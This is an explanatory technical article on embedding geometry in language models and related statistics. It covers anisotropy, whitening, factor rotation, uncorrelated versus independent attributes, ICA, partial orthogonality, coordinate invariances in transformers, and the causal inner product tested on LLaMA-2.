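A shared mean raises the cosine between any two embeddings. Suppose the mean has length 3 and each item adds a vector of length 1, orthogonal to the mean and to the vectors of other items. The dot product of any two embeddings is 9 and each has squared length 10, so their cosine is 0.9, even though the items share only the mean. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports such a mean in the input embeddings of six open language models. The mean was longest in GPT-OSS-120B, at about 22, roughly a hundred times its length in the other models. Before the researchers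 subtracted the mean, unrelated words had cosines about as high as those of related words such as "run" and "running".

Subtracting one group's mean embedding from another's to get a contrast direction cancels any shared mean, but dominant directions still affect the result. Suppose two attributes shift the embedding along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the first coordinate is a dominant one that depends on how common a text's words are. If the items with each attribute also use more common words, their contrast directions might be (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The cosine between these is 4/5 = 0.8, all of which comes from the dominant coordinate.

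The usual measure of anisotropy, the average cosine between random pairs of embeddings, does not distinguish the two conditions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts it with IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over all dimensions. Measurements by Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, show how far the two conditions can diverge:

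| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B but no dominant coordinate. E5-large and all-MiniLM-L6 are trained to produce embeddings for comparison by cosine, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B are ordinary language models.

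Parupudi also tested whether dominant directions make cosines less informative. Nine of the 19 models in the study had a coordinate with more than 1% of the variance. In these nine, the cosine between two sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with labels of their similarity or logical relation. The correlation rose to 0.42 when Parupudi removed the ten principal directions with the most variance, whereas removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten models, removing the top directions slightly reduced the correlation, which suggests those directions contained useful information.

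Newer models can be extremely anisotropic. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 language models, each at the layer where its representations of different languages overlapped most. The average cosine between random embeddings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It was 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but capturing 98% of the variance required 3,477 principal directions in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B.

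Those two directions contained almost no information about language. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In the affected layers of Qwen3 and two other model families, the classifiers did no better than chance when they used only the dominant directions, but were 96% to 99% accurate when they used only the remaining ones. So an attribute can be easy to read from an embedding and still have almost no influence on the cosine between two embeddings.

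Anisotropy complicates measurement but doesn't necessarily harm the model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the most anisotropic families in the comparison, were also the best at applying what they had learned from English training examples to other languages. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of anisotropy, including the effects of rare words on training and the attention mechanism itself. It also notes that a perfectly even spread is not always compatible with clustered embeddings.

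Whitening removes both the shared mean and the dominant directions. But it gives every direction the same variance, including those that contain little but noise, and it can make embeddings agree less with human ratings of words. It also requires more items than dimensions, since otherwise some directions have no variance and Σ^(-1/2) does not exist.

### Orthogonal and oblique rotation in factor analysis

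Psychologists faced a similar choice between orthogonal and oblique directions long before neural networks. In factor analysis, they explain the correlations among many measured variables, such as test scores, by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal and numerical ability. Each variable is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder. This is the same additive model, with variables in place of embedding coordinates and factors in place of attributes.

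The data do not determine the factors uniquely. Multiplying the table of weights by an invertible matrix and the factors by its inverse leaves the fit unchanged, just as in Cain's argument about networks. Analysts therefore choose the version that is easiest to interpret, usually one with simple structure, in which each variable has a large weight on one factor and weights near zero on the others. They call this step rotation, and there are two main kinds:

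- Orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. The best-known method is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It turns the axes rigidly to the position where the squared weights on each factor vary most, so that they tend to be either large or close to zero.
- Oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate. Oblimin has a setting that controls how strongly they may do so. Promax starts from a varimax solution, raises the weights to a power to exaggerate the difference between large and small ones, and then looks for factors whose weights come close to that target. As RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, explains, promax uses a general linear transformation rather than a rigid rotation.

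Analysts allow oblique factors because many traits are correlated in the population. For instance, people with high verbal ability tend to have high numerical ability too. If the factors must be uncorrelated, the correlation between the traits appears instead as extra weights that blur the simple structure.

A promax example in *Oblique Rotation Explained* (2014) has ten variables and two factors that correlate at 0.393. The first variable has a weight of 0.02 on the first factor and 0.55 on the second. If we replace the factors with the closest uncorrelated pair and keep the same fit, the weights become about 0.13 and 0.54, so the variable no longer belongs clearly to one factor. The same happens to the other nine variables.

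With oblique factors, two tables describe how variables relate to factors. The pattern matrix contains the weights that reproduce the variables from the factors. The structure matrix contains the correlations between variables and factors, and equals the pattern matrix multiplied by the table of correlations between the factors. In the promax example, the first variable has a weight of only 0.02 on the first factor, but its correlation with that factor is about 0.02 + 0.393·0.55 = 0.23, because the variable also depends on the second factor, which is correlated with the first. Analysts disagree about which table better shows what a factor means.

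In an embedding space, each column of the pattern matrix is the encoding direction of a factor. Each column of the structure matrix corresponds to a contrast direction, because it includes the effects of any correlated factors. In the earlier example, with encoding directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a correlation of 0.5, the contrast directions are the columns of the structure matrix, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

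In factor analysis, "oblique" refers to the angle between factors in subject space, where the cosine is the correlation by definition. *way number eight of looking at the correlation coefficient* quotes a complaint from 2002 that students wrongly imagine the factors rotating in the space of the variables. The angles in the two spaces can differ greatly. In the promax example, the factors have a cosine of 0.393 in subject space, but their encoding directions, the columns of the pattern matrix, are almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.001.

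That right angle comes partly from the method, because Promax tends to produce weights near zero. When each variable has a sizeable weight on only one factor, the columns of the pattern matrix must be nearly orthogonal.

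## Zero correlation, independence and conditional independence

After whitening, a right angle between two readouts means their scores are uncorrelated. But attributes with more than two values can be uncorrelated and still dependent.

For example, suppose a review's sentiment is -1, 0 or +1, each in a third of reviews, and its opinion strength is the square of its sentiment. Strength is then 1 for positive and negative reviews and 0 for neutral ones. The average sentiment is zero, so the covariance is the average of sentiment times strength, which is (-1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. The attributes are uncorrelated, although sentiment completely determines strength. A linear probe given only the sentiment could not predict the strength, but a classifier that ignored the sign of the sentiment would predict it perfectly. Any variable distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square,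 because the positive and negative products cancel.

Jointly Gaussian variables are the main case in which zero correlation implies independence. Variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Their means and covariances determine their joint distribution. If two of them have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, their joint density is proportional to exp(-(x² + y²)/2). This equals exp(-x²/2) times exp(-y²/2), so the value of x gives no information about y.

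Zero correlation implies independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian, but not if each is only normal by itself. Suppose x is normal with mean zero, and y equals x or -x depending on a fair coin flip. Then y is also normal and uncorrelated with x, but the two are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. They are not jointly Gaussian, since their sum is zero half of the time. Embeddings that form clusters, such as one per language, are not jointly Gaussian either.

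### Coordinates on a sphere

Wang and Isola argued that contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, pushes unit-length embeddings towards an even spread over the sphere. If the spread were exactly even, the cosine between two readouts would equal the correlation between their scores, without any whitening. Even then, orthogonal readouts would have uncorrelated but dependent scores.

Take a point spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions:

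1. Reversing the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average product of two coordinates is zero and they are uncorrelated.
2. The squares of the coordinates always add up to 1, so the variance of their sum is zero.
3. If each square has variance V and each pair of squares has covariance C, the variance of the sum is d·V + d(d - 1)·C.
4. Setting this to zero gives C/V = -1/(d - 1), which is the correlation between two squares.

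For a uniformly random unit vector, the correlation between the squares of two coordinates is -0.5 in three dimensions and about -0.001 in a thousand. In three dimensions, a first coordinate of 0.9 leaves only 0.19 for the other two squares, so neither of the other coordinates can be larger than 0.44. In a thousand dimensions, the square of one coordinate is usually about a thousandth of the sum, and knowing it barely helps predict any other coordinate. The coordinates are still strongly dependent as a group, because any 999 of them determine the size of the last.

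These coordinates are also mean independent, a condition stronger than zero correlation but weaker than independence. One variable is mean independent of another if its average is the same whatever the value of the other. On the sphere, each coordinate averages zero whatever the value of another. In the review example, mean independence holds in only one direction, because sentiment averages zero at either strength but average strength depends on sentiment.

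### Independent component analysis

The coordinates of whitened embeddings are uncorrelated on every set of orthogonal axes, so correlation can't be used to choose among them. Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the embeddings, then looks for the rotation that makes their coordinates as close to independent as possible.

Suppose two independent attributes, each valued +1 or -1, place the whitened embeddings at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 - z2)/√2. Like the old ones, they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but for each item exactly one of them is zero, so they are dependent. ICA would recover the original axes.

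ICA finds the rotation by looking for coordinates whose distributions are far from normal. The mutual information among the coordinates, which measures their total dependence, is the sum of their separate entropies (a measure of unpredictability) minus their joint entropy. Rotation does not change the joint entropy, so minimising the dependence means minimising the sum of the separate entropies. Among distributions with the same variance, the normal has the highest entropy, so the best axes are those with the least normal coordinates. In the example, each original attribute has only two values, while each mixed coordinate is most often zero, so its distribution is closer to a bell shape.

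ICA cannot identify a unique set of axes if the embeddings are jointly Gaussian, since the whitened coordinates are then independent along every set of orthogonal axes. It also fails if the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere, because rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that full independence is not always necessary, because the distribution of the underlying variables usually still determines the axes if the variables are mean independent of one another. Exceptions include the uniform distribution on a sphere.

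*Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) uses simulated data to show that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated coordinates with as much variance as possible, produced two coordinates with a distance correlation of about 0.25. Distance correlation is zero only for independent variables. A neural network trained to remove every kind of dependence recovered the two independent factors behind the data, with a distance correlation of about 0.008.

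ICA whitens the embeddings first, so the right angles between its axes are not evidence that a model places independent attributes at right angles in its own coordinates.

### Dependence that remains in word embeddings

ICA finds the most independent axes available, but they may still be dependent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured how much dependence remained in 300-dimensional vectors for about 254,000 words. They identified each component by the words with the largest values on it, such as dishes, sauce and fried for one component and beer, ale and brewing for another.

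For each pair of components, they squared each word's two values, multiplied the squares and averaged the products over all words. Each component has variance 1, so the average is 1 if the two components are independent. Any other value proves dependence, though dependent components can also give 1. In the square example, the average is 1 for the original axes and 0 for the rotated ones.

All pairs were uncorrelated, but many were clearly dependent:

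| First component | Second component | Average product of squares |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins | acid, hydrogen | 2.323 |
| blood, organs | disorder, mental | 2.124 |
| greek, athens | goddess, gods | 1.997 |
| dishes, sauce | beer, ale | 1.927 |
| el, spanish | windows, unix | 0.992 |
| dishes, sauce | statesman, astronomer | 0.990 |

Points spread evenly on a sphere in 300 dimensions would give 300/302, or 0.993, so the high values are far above what a fixed length could produce.

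The high values come from words with large values on both components. Ribose and deoxyribose, sugars found in RNA and DNA, contribute most to the first pair in the table. The names of Greek gods, such as Demeter and Hephaestus, contribute most to the third. Since the correlation is zero, negative products from other words must cancel these words' positive products.

To test whether dependence reflects meaning, Oyama and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini, a small language model, the top words of 100 components. For each component, the model chose whether its most dependent partner or a component with little dependence on it was more closely related to it. The model chose the dependent partner 69% of the time and the other component 27%. When the fifth most dependent partner was used instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence measure is therefore an informative but rough guide to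 meaning.

The dependence also helped shorten the vectors. The researchers reduced them to ten dimensions by grouping dependent components and averaging each group. The rank correlation between the shortened vectors' cosines and human ratings of word similarity was 0.18, compared with 0.12 for random groups. Components for related topics such as food and drink can therefore be exactly orthogonal after whitening and still share information that their angle does not show. The study covered only one kind of static word vector, so it does not show how much dependence remains in the inner layers of language models.

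### Partial orthogonality

Two attributes can also be related only through a third. Conditional independence means that, once the third is known, neither gives any more information about the other. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) proposed a geometric counterpart for word embeddings. For example, the vectors for eggplant and tomato are fairly similar because both are vegetables. If we remove the part of each that lies along the vector for vegetable, the remainders should be orthogonal.

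In general, two vectors a and b are partially orthogonal given c if their remainders are orthogonal after we project out c. For vectors of length one, the remainder of a is a - (a·c)c. Suppose a and b each have a cosine of 0.7 with c and a cosine of 0.49 with each other. The remainders are a - 0.7c and b - 0.7c, and their dot product is

0.49 - 0.7·0.7 - 0.7·0.7 + 0.7·0.7 = 0

The angle between a and b is about 61 degrees, but their common relation to c accounts for all of the overlap. If the cosine between a and b were 0.6, the dot product of their remainders after removing the components along c would be 0.11. Each remainder has a squared length of 1 - 0.49 = 0.51, so the cosine between them would be 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22.

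Projecting out a direction can also make orthogonal vectors non-orthogonal. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if we project out (1, 1), the remainders are (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Similarly, conditioning can make independent variables dependent. Two dice are independent, but if we know that they total seven, a higher number on one means a lower number on the other.

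When the vectors are centred lists of values in subject space, the cosine of the remainders is the partial correlation, which measures how two variables are related after a linear adjustment for others. Zero partial correlation guarantees conditional independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian, but not in general. In an embedding space, a and b are usually word vectors, and the cosine of their remainders doesn't automatically have a statistical meaning.

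### Which rules of independence hold

It is hard to define what it means for eggplant and tomato to be independent given vegetable, since these are words rather than random variables. Jiang and colleagues argued that any sensible definition should obey the general rules of conditional independence, and checked which of them partial orthogonality obeys. In the table, A, B, C and D are separate groups of variables or vectors, and ⟂ means "is independent of":

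| Rule | Statement | In probability | For partial orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If A ⟂ B given C, then B ⟂ A given C | Always holds | Always holds |
| Decomposition | If A ⟂ (B, D) given C, then A ⟂ B and A ⟂ D given C | Always holds | Always holds |
| Weak union | If A ⟂ (B, D) given C, then A ⟂ B given (C, D) | Always holds | Always holds |
| Contraction | If A ⟂ B given C and A ⟂ D given (B, C), then A ⟂ (B, D) given C | Always holds | Always holds |
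| Intersection | If A ⟂ B given (C, D) and A ⟂ C given (B, D), then A ⟂ (B, C) given D | Holds if the density is positive everywhere | Holds if no vector is a weighted sum of others |
| Composition | If A ⟂ B given C and A ⟂ D given C, then A ⟂ (B, D) given C | Can fail | Always holds |

If you flip two fair coins and record whether they match, the result is independent of each coin separately, but the two coins together determine it. Angles between vectors cannot express this pattern, because a vector orthogonal to two others is orthogonal to every weighted sum of them.

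Intersection fails for real embeddings because there are far more words than dimensions, so some vectors must be weighted sums of others. The simplest case is a pair of synonyms, such as eggplant and aubergine, if they have the same vector. Projecting out either word leaves nothing of the other, so purple is independent of eggplant given aubergine, and of aubergine given eggplant. Intersection would then imply that purple is independent of both words with nothing projected out, which is false if purple's vector is not orthogonal to theirs. More generally, if we project out enough words to span the whole space, nothing remains of any word, and every pair counts as independent.

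This affects the search for a word's Markov boundary, a minimal set of other words that makes it independent of the rest. A word can have several such sets when intersection fails. If its vector is a weighted sum of other words' vectors, as is likely with a large vocabulary, each of these sets must reproduce the vector exactly. Jiang and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition to require only that the word's remainder have an average cosine of zero with the remainders of other words. This condition is much weaker because large positive and negative cosines can cancel.

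### Tests on CLIP

Jiang and colleagues tested these ideas on CLIP's embeddings of 49,815 English words, excluding near-synonyms of each word under study. They first projected out the names of nine categories, such as vehicles, animals and tools, one at a time. Each category had ten words, and the cosines between them generally fell more than those between other words when the category's name was projected out. Projecting out food also reduced the cosines between beverages, perhaps because food can include drink.

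The test of whether words are independent given their category is how close their cosines are to zero after the projection. A fall in the cosines does not show independence, because projecting out a vector generally affects the words closest to it most, so the cosines would fall even if much of the overlap remained.

In a second test, the researchers projected out sets of 50 random words and looked for the words that still had the highest cosines with a target. The closest words to "king" included "mister", "killed" and "outdo" before the projection, and "royalty", "princess" and "ruling" after it. For 300 common nouns, the average similarity between each target and its ten closest words, measured using a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings, rose from 0.343 to 0.422. Part of this gain may come from removing the shared mean of the embeddings, since a set of random words contains much of it.

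They then used the words that survived the random projections as candidates for the relaxed Markov boundary. The average remaining cosine was 0.345 with one candidate, 0.054 with five and 0.008 with ten. Some of this decline is automatic, because the search can choose from more combinations. For "eggplant", the pair "purple" and "vegetable" gave a lower average than the other sets compared, which fits the intuition that little else distinguishes the word.

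Jiang and colleagues also proved that, for any joint distribution of a finite set of random variables, each variable can be assigned a vector so that partial orthogonality always implies conditional independence. The converse holds only for some distributions, so an oblique angle need not mean dependence. The construction uses as many dimensions as variables, although random projection can give an approximate version with fewer dimensions when each variable depends directly on only a few others. The proof shows only that such vectors exist, and the researchers left open whether training produces them in CLIP.

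### Conditional dependence and causal graphs

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the angles between remainders to name unlabelled variables, such as a car's sensor channels. Its system, CausalBridge, first infers a graph of which variables cause which from the measurements. It then assigns each variable a vector in the embedding space of a text encoder, a model that turns phrases into vectors. Variables with known names keep the embeddings of those names. The system adjusts the other vectors so that those of independent variables are close to orthogonal. It also makes the cosine between two remainders, the parts left after subtracting what the variables' causes explain, match the dependence left in the data. A language model then turns each resulting vector into a name.

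The theory links these cosines to conditional mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other once others are known. Draw a random vector Z with independent standard normal coordinates, and give each variable the value of its own vector's dot product with Z. These values are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the dot products of the vectors. If c is the cosine between two remainders after projection, the conditional mutual information is

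I = -½ ln(1 - c²)

This is zero when the remainders are orthogonal and about 0.22 when c = 0.6. The result is exact for the artificial Gaussian variables built from the vectors. It applies to the measured variables only to the extent that the cosines match those variables' dependence.

Several of the assumptions are strong:

- The causal graph has no loops. Cars and robots constantly correct their own movements, so their variables influence one another in both directions. CausalBridge separates cause and effect by comparing successive moments, but then merges these into one graph, which can bring loops back.
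- Variables are independent exactly when the graph separates them. This fails if two causal paths cancel, or if one variable fully determines another. On one straight drive, the speed channels had correlations of 1.00, so the data could not distinguish them.
- Hidden variables, such as the anxiety behind a set of questionnaire answers, have linear effects with independent noise. Answers on a rating scale fit this only approximately.
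- The cosine between two names reflects the dependence between the variables. But "lateral acceleration" and "vertical acceleration" are similar phrases whether or not the two readings are related.

The conditions can also conflict. In an exact solution, a variable's causes would fully explain its vector, so there would be no remainder whose angle could match any dependence left in the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not allow an exact solution, so their solution is a compromise. They also retrained the text encoder on the same kinds of relations from other data, so its angles are not those of an ordinary text encoder.

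CausalBridge often produced better names than other methods. When half of the channel names were hidden on ten drives of a car, it identified 37% of the hidden channels, compared with 17% for the best alternative. But its inferred graphs contained at most two of the nine causal links in a reference graph based on vehicle dynamics, and it identified fewer channels (30%) when given the reference graph instead. CausalBridge also gives the language model a list of the named channels most correlated with each unnamed one, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the angles between remainders capture the true conditional dependences.

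## Choosing an inner product in which independent attributes are orthogonal

The angles between attributes depend on the choice of coordinates, which a network's outputs often do not determine. By the argument from Cain above, a linear layer gives the same output if we multiply its embeddings by an invertible matrix D and its weights by the inverse of D. The encoding directions a1 and a2 then become Da1 and Da2, and some angles change unless D only rotates, reflects or evenly scales the space. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input but have different angles between their attributes.

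For example, let D be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between them changes from 90 to 45 degrees. If two directions are not parallel, a suitable D can give them any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

We can also keep the coordinates and change how we measure angles. An inner product generalises the dot product to uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix with vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero v. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix, M = I. Since (Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv, changing coordinates with D has the same effect on angles as using M = DᵀD in the old coordinates.

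The size of the effect depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. In the network trained on photographs, Cain also varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. No cosine changed at a condition number of 1, but at 20 the average change in cosine was 0.08 and about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices, so the results show how much angles can differ between equivalent networks, but not how much they differ between networks that people actually train.

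This freedom has a limit. *All or None* (2024) reviews a theorem about language models that have the same number of dimensions and give identical next-word probabilities. If their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates the two models' embeddings. An attribute that is a direction in one model is then a direction in the other, though perhaps at different angles to other directions. The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly equal probabilities whose embeddings are related only by a non-linear map.

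### Arbitrary cosines in recommender systems

Ordinary training can leave the angles between embeddings undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict which items a user will like. Each user and each item has an embedding, and their dot product is the predicted interest. Training also penalises large numbers, and the angles depend on the form of this penalty.

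One common penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices. Doubling the first coordinate of every user and halving that of every item changes the cosines between items, but not the predictions or the penalty. Steck and colleagues give an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, where one rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero without changing the recommendations. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50-dimensional embeddings, and found that three reasonable rescalings gave very different patterns of cosines between items.

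The other penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, and it fixes the scale. Suppose the squares of one coordinate add up to 4 over all users and 1 over all items. Multiplying the coordinate by d for users and by 1/d for items gives a penalty of 4d² + 1/d², which is 5 at d = 1 and has its minimum of 4 at d² = 0.5. Only rotations then remain free, and they preserve angles, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues left open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

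Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from training, not from cosine similarity. If training requires embeddings to have length one, as in CLIP, rescaling them would break that requirement. Scaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, because training has already stretched the space arbitrarily.

Bouhsine's proof leaves out some exceptions. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71) are orthogonal and have length one. If we multiply first coordinates by 1.22 and second coordinates by 0.71, they become about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, -0.5), which still have length one but are 60 degrees apart. Such a rescaling is very unlikely to exist for a large and varied set of embeddings, because every embedding would have to satisfy the same extra equation. Training on the sphere therefore fixes the angles in practice, but the fixed angles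 need not reflect which attributes are independent.

### How far architecture and training fix the angles

Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running internal vector, the residual stream. A normalisation step rescales this vector before each layer uses it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation does not change this value, so *SliceGPT* (2024) could rotate the vectors of such models and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing the output. Stretching the vectors unevenly would change the output.

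Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay separate from the weights and distinguish every coordinate, only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates remain possible. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, ranked other parts of a network by the same kind of freedom:

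| What uses the vector next | Changes of coordinates that the weights can undo | Can angles change? |
|---|---|---|
| Only linear steps, as within an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Yes |
| RMSNorm, with gains folded into the next weights | Rotations and reflections | No |
| RMSNorm, with separate gains | Reorderings and sign changes | No |
| A smooth function of each coordinate, such as GELU | Reorderings | No |

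Angles in the residual stream are thus much less arbitrary than those inside an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between words. But folding the gains into the weights can still change angles, because it stretches some coordinates more than others. For instance, gains of 2 and 1 turn the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1) into (2, 1) and (2, -1). This raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6, as whitening did for the readouts in the earlier example, although the model still computes the same function.

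*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that the final normalisation places embeddings on a sphere, which the output weights stretch into an ellipse of scores. In principle, the shape of the ellipse determines the angles between differences of the folded output vectors. But an equivalent network without the normalisation could have different angles.

Training narrows the choice further. Weight decay, which shrinks weights in proportion to their size, acts much like the separate penalties in matrix factorisation and so favours some scales over others. The training algorithm also matters. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If the axes had no special role, large features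 would be spread over many coordinates. The extremes persisted when they replaced the normalisation with one that treats all axes alike, and rotating the trained model hardly affected its performance. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update separately.

Later experiments support that suspicion. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a small language model trained with plain gradient descent had no special axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates of a matrix factorisation left the result of gradient descent unchanged up to rounding error, but changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. The rotation made Adam's solutions neither better nor worse on average. Special axes do not determine the angles between vectors, though, because rotating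 a set of vectors preserves every angle between them.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing trained models. It measured the distances between the same 20,000 words and word fragments in different models, and found that these distances were highly correlated for most models from the same family. The correlation was near 1 for Llama 3 models before and after instruction training, but this is expected because both versions start from the same weights. The angles in real models are more stable than the argument about linear layers suggests, though stability alone does not show that a right angle means independence.

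### Causally separable attributes

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) chose the inner product on the principle that attributes that can vary independently should be orthogonal. They call such attributes causally separable. For example, gender and language are causally separable because the words king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes. Verb tense and noun number are not separable either, because they apply to different kinds of words.

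Two attributes are causally separable if each can be changed without changing the other, even if they are correlated in the data. For example, French texts might be mostly about men, but one can still change the gender of a French word without changing its language.

The method uses the last step of a language model. The model turns a context x into a final embedding λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If we take the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the common scaling factor cancels:

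log(P(queen)/P(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) - γ(king))

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a readout direction for contexts. Park and colleagues say that an attribute has a linear representation if the differences within its counterfactual pairs all point the same way. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in that attribute. The gender readout r1 is the shared direction of queen minus king, woman minus man and so on. Each of these pairs holds language fixed, whereas a probe trained on text in which language and gender were correlated could mix the two.

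The encoding direction a1 is the change in λ that makes feminine words more likely and leaves other separable attributes unchanged. It must satisfy a1·r1 > 0, and a1·r2 = 0 for the readout r2 of every such attribute. This is the dual-basis condition from earlier, up to the lengths of the vectors.

A causal inner product is one in which the readouts of separable attributes are orthogonal, so that r1ᵀMr2 = 0. The vector Mr1 then has a dot product of zero with every other separable readout and a positive one with r1, so it meets both conditions for a1. If there are enough separable attributes to span the space, no other direction meets them. The matrix M therefore converts readout directions into encoding directions, and word pairs are enough to find a steering vector.

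The earlier example of oblique encoding shows how this works. The readouts were r1 = (1, -0.75) and r2 = (0, 1.25), with an ordinary cosine of -0.6. Let M have rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Then:

- Mr1 = (1, 0), the first encoding direction
- Mr2 = (0.6, 0.8), the second encoding direction
- r1ᵀMr2 = 1·0.6 - 0.75·0.8 = 0

We could find such an M for any set of readouts in which none is a weighted sum of the others, so finding an inner product that makes a few dozen attributes orthogonal is not evidence about a model. But a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product. If a model has more mutually separable attributes than dimensions, as in superposition, it has no exact causal inner product.

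### An inner product from the vocabulary

Building M from the attributes themselves would require thousands of them, each with good word pairs. Park and colleagues avoided this by assuming that a word's scores on two causally separable attributes are independent if the word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, with rare words as likely to be drawn as common ones. The assumption does not extend to running text, where a French word might be evidence about gender.

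Let γ be the output vector of the random word and let the columns of R be the readouts of d mutually separable attributes that span the space. The inner product follows in five steps:

1. Scale each readout to length one under the unknown M. The readouts are also orthogonal, so RᵀMR = I, which means that M⁻¹ = RRᵀ.
2. The encoding direction of attribute i is Mri, so the word's score on that attribute is riᵀMγ.
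3. Independent scores have zero covariance, so the covariance matrix of all the scores, RᵀM Cov(γ) MR, is a diagonal matrix V.
4. By step 1, RᵀM = R⁻¹, so Cov(γ) = RVRᵀ.
5. If V is the identity, Cov(γ) = RRᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The inner product of two readouts u and v is then

uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

The derivation assumes independence but uses only zero covariance, which is a weaker condition. The result is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and taking the ordinary dot product. It is also a case of an earlier result, that uncorrelated attributes have orthogonal encoding directions after whitening, with the words of the vocabulary as the items. The difference between the output vectors of two words that differ in gender is the direction that encodes gender among output vectors, and it can also be used to read gender from contexts.

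There is no theoretical reason for V to be the identity. V contains the variance of each attribute's score over the vocabulary, and Park and colleagues set all of these variances to 1 for convenience. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, but orthogonality imposes only d(d - 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d parameters undetermined (4,096 in the model they tested).

This choice does not affect the right angles between the separable attributes in R, because step 4 implies that RᵀCov(γ)⁻¹R = V⁻¹, which is diagonal for any V. The choice does affect other angles. Suppose the scores of two attributes have variances 1 and 0.25. Then r1 + r2 and r1 - r2 are orthogonal under the M of step 1, but their cosine under Cov(γ)⁻¹ is (1 - 4)/(1 + 4) = -0.6.

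### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). They used 27 attributes, mostly from a standard set of word analogies. They defined each attribute with 4 to 63 word pairs, such as "album" and "albums" for plural nouns.

They first checked whether the pairs for an attribute point in a common direction. They compared each pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs, and used 100,000 random word pairs as a baseline. For 26 attributes, the real pairs were clearly better aligned than the random ones. The exception was thing-to-part, with pairs such as bus and seats, perhaps because the relation between a thing and its part varies too much from pair to pair.

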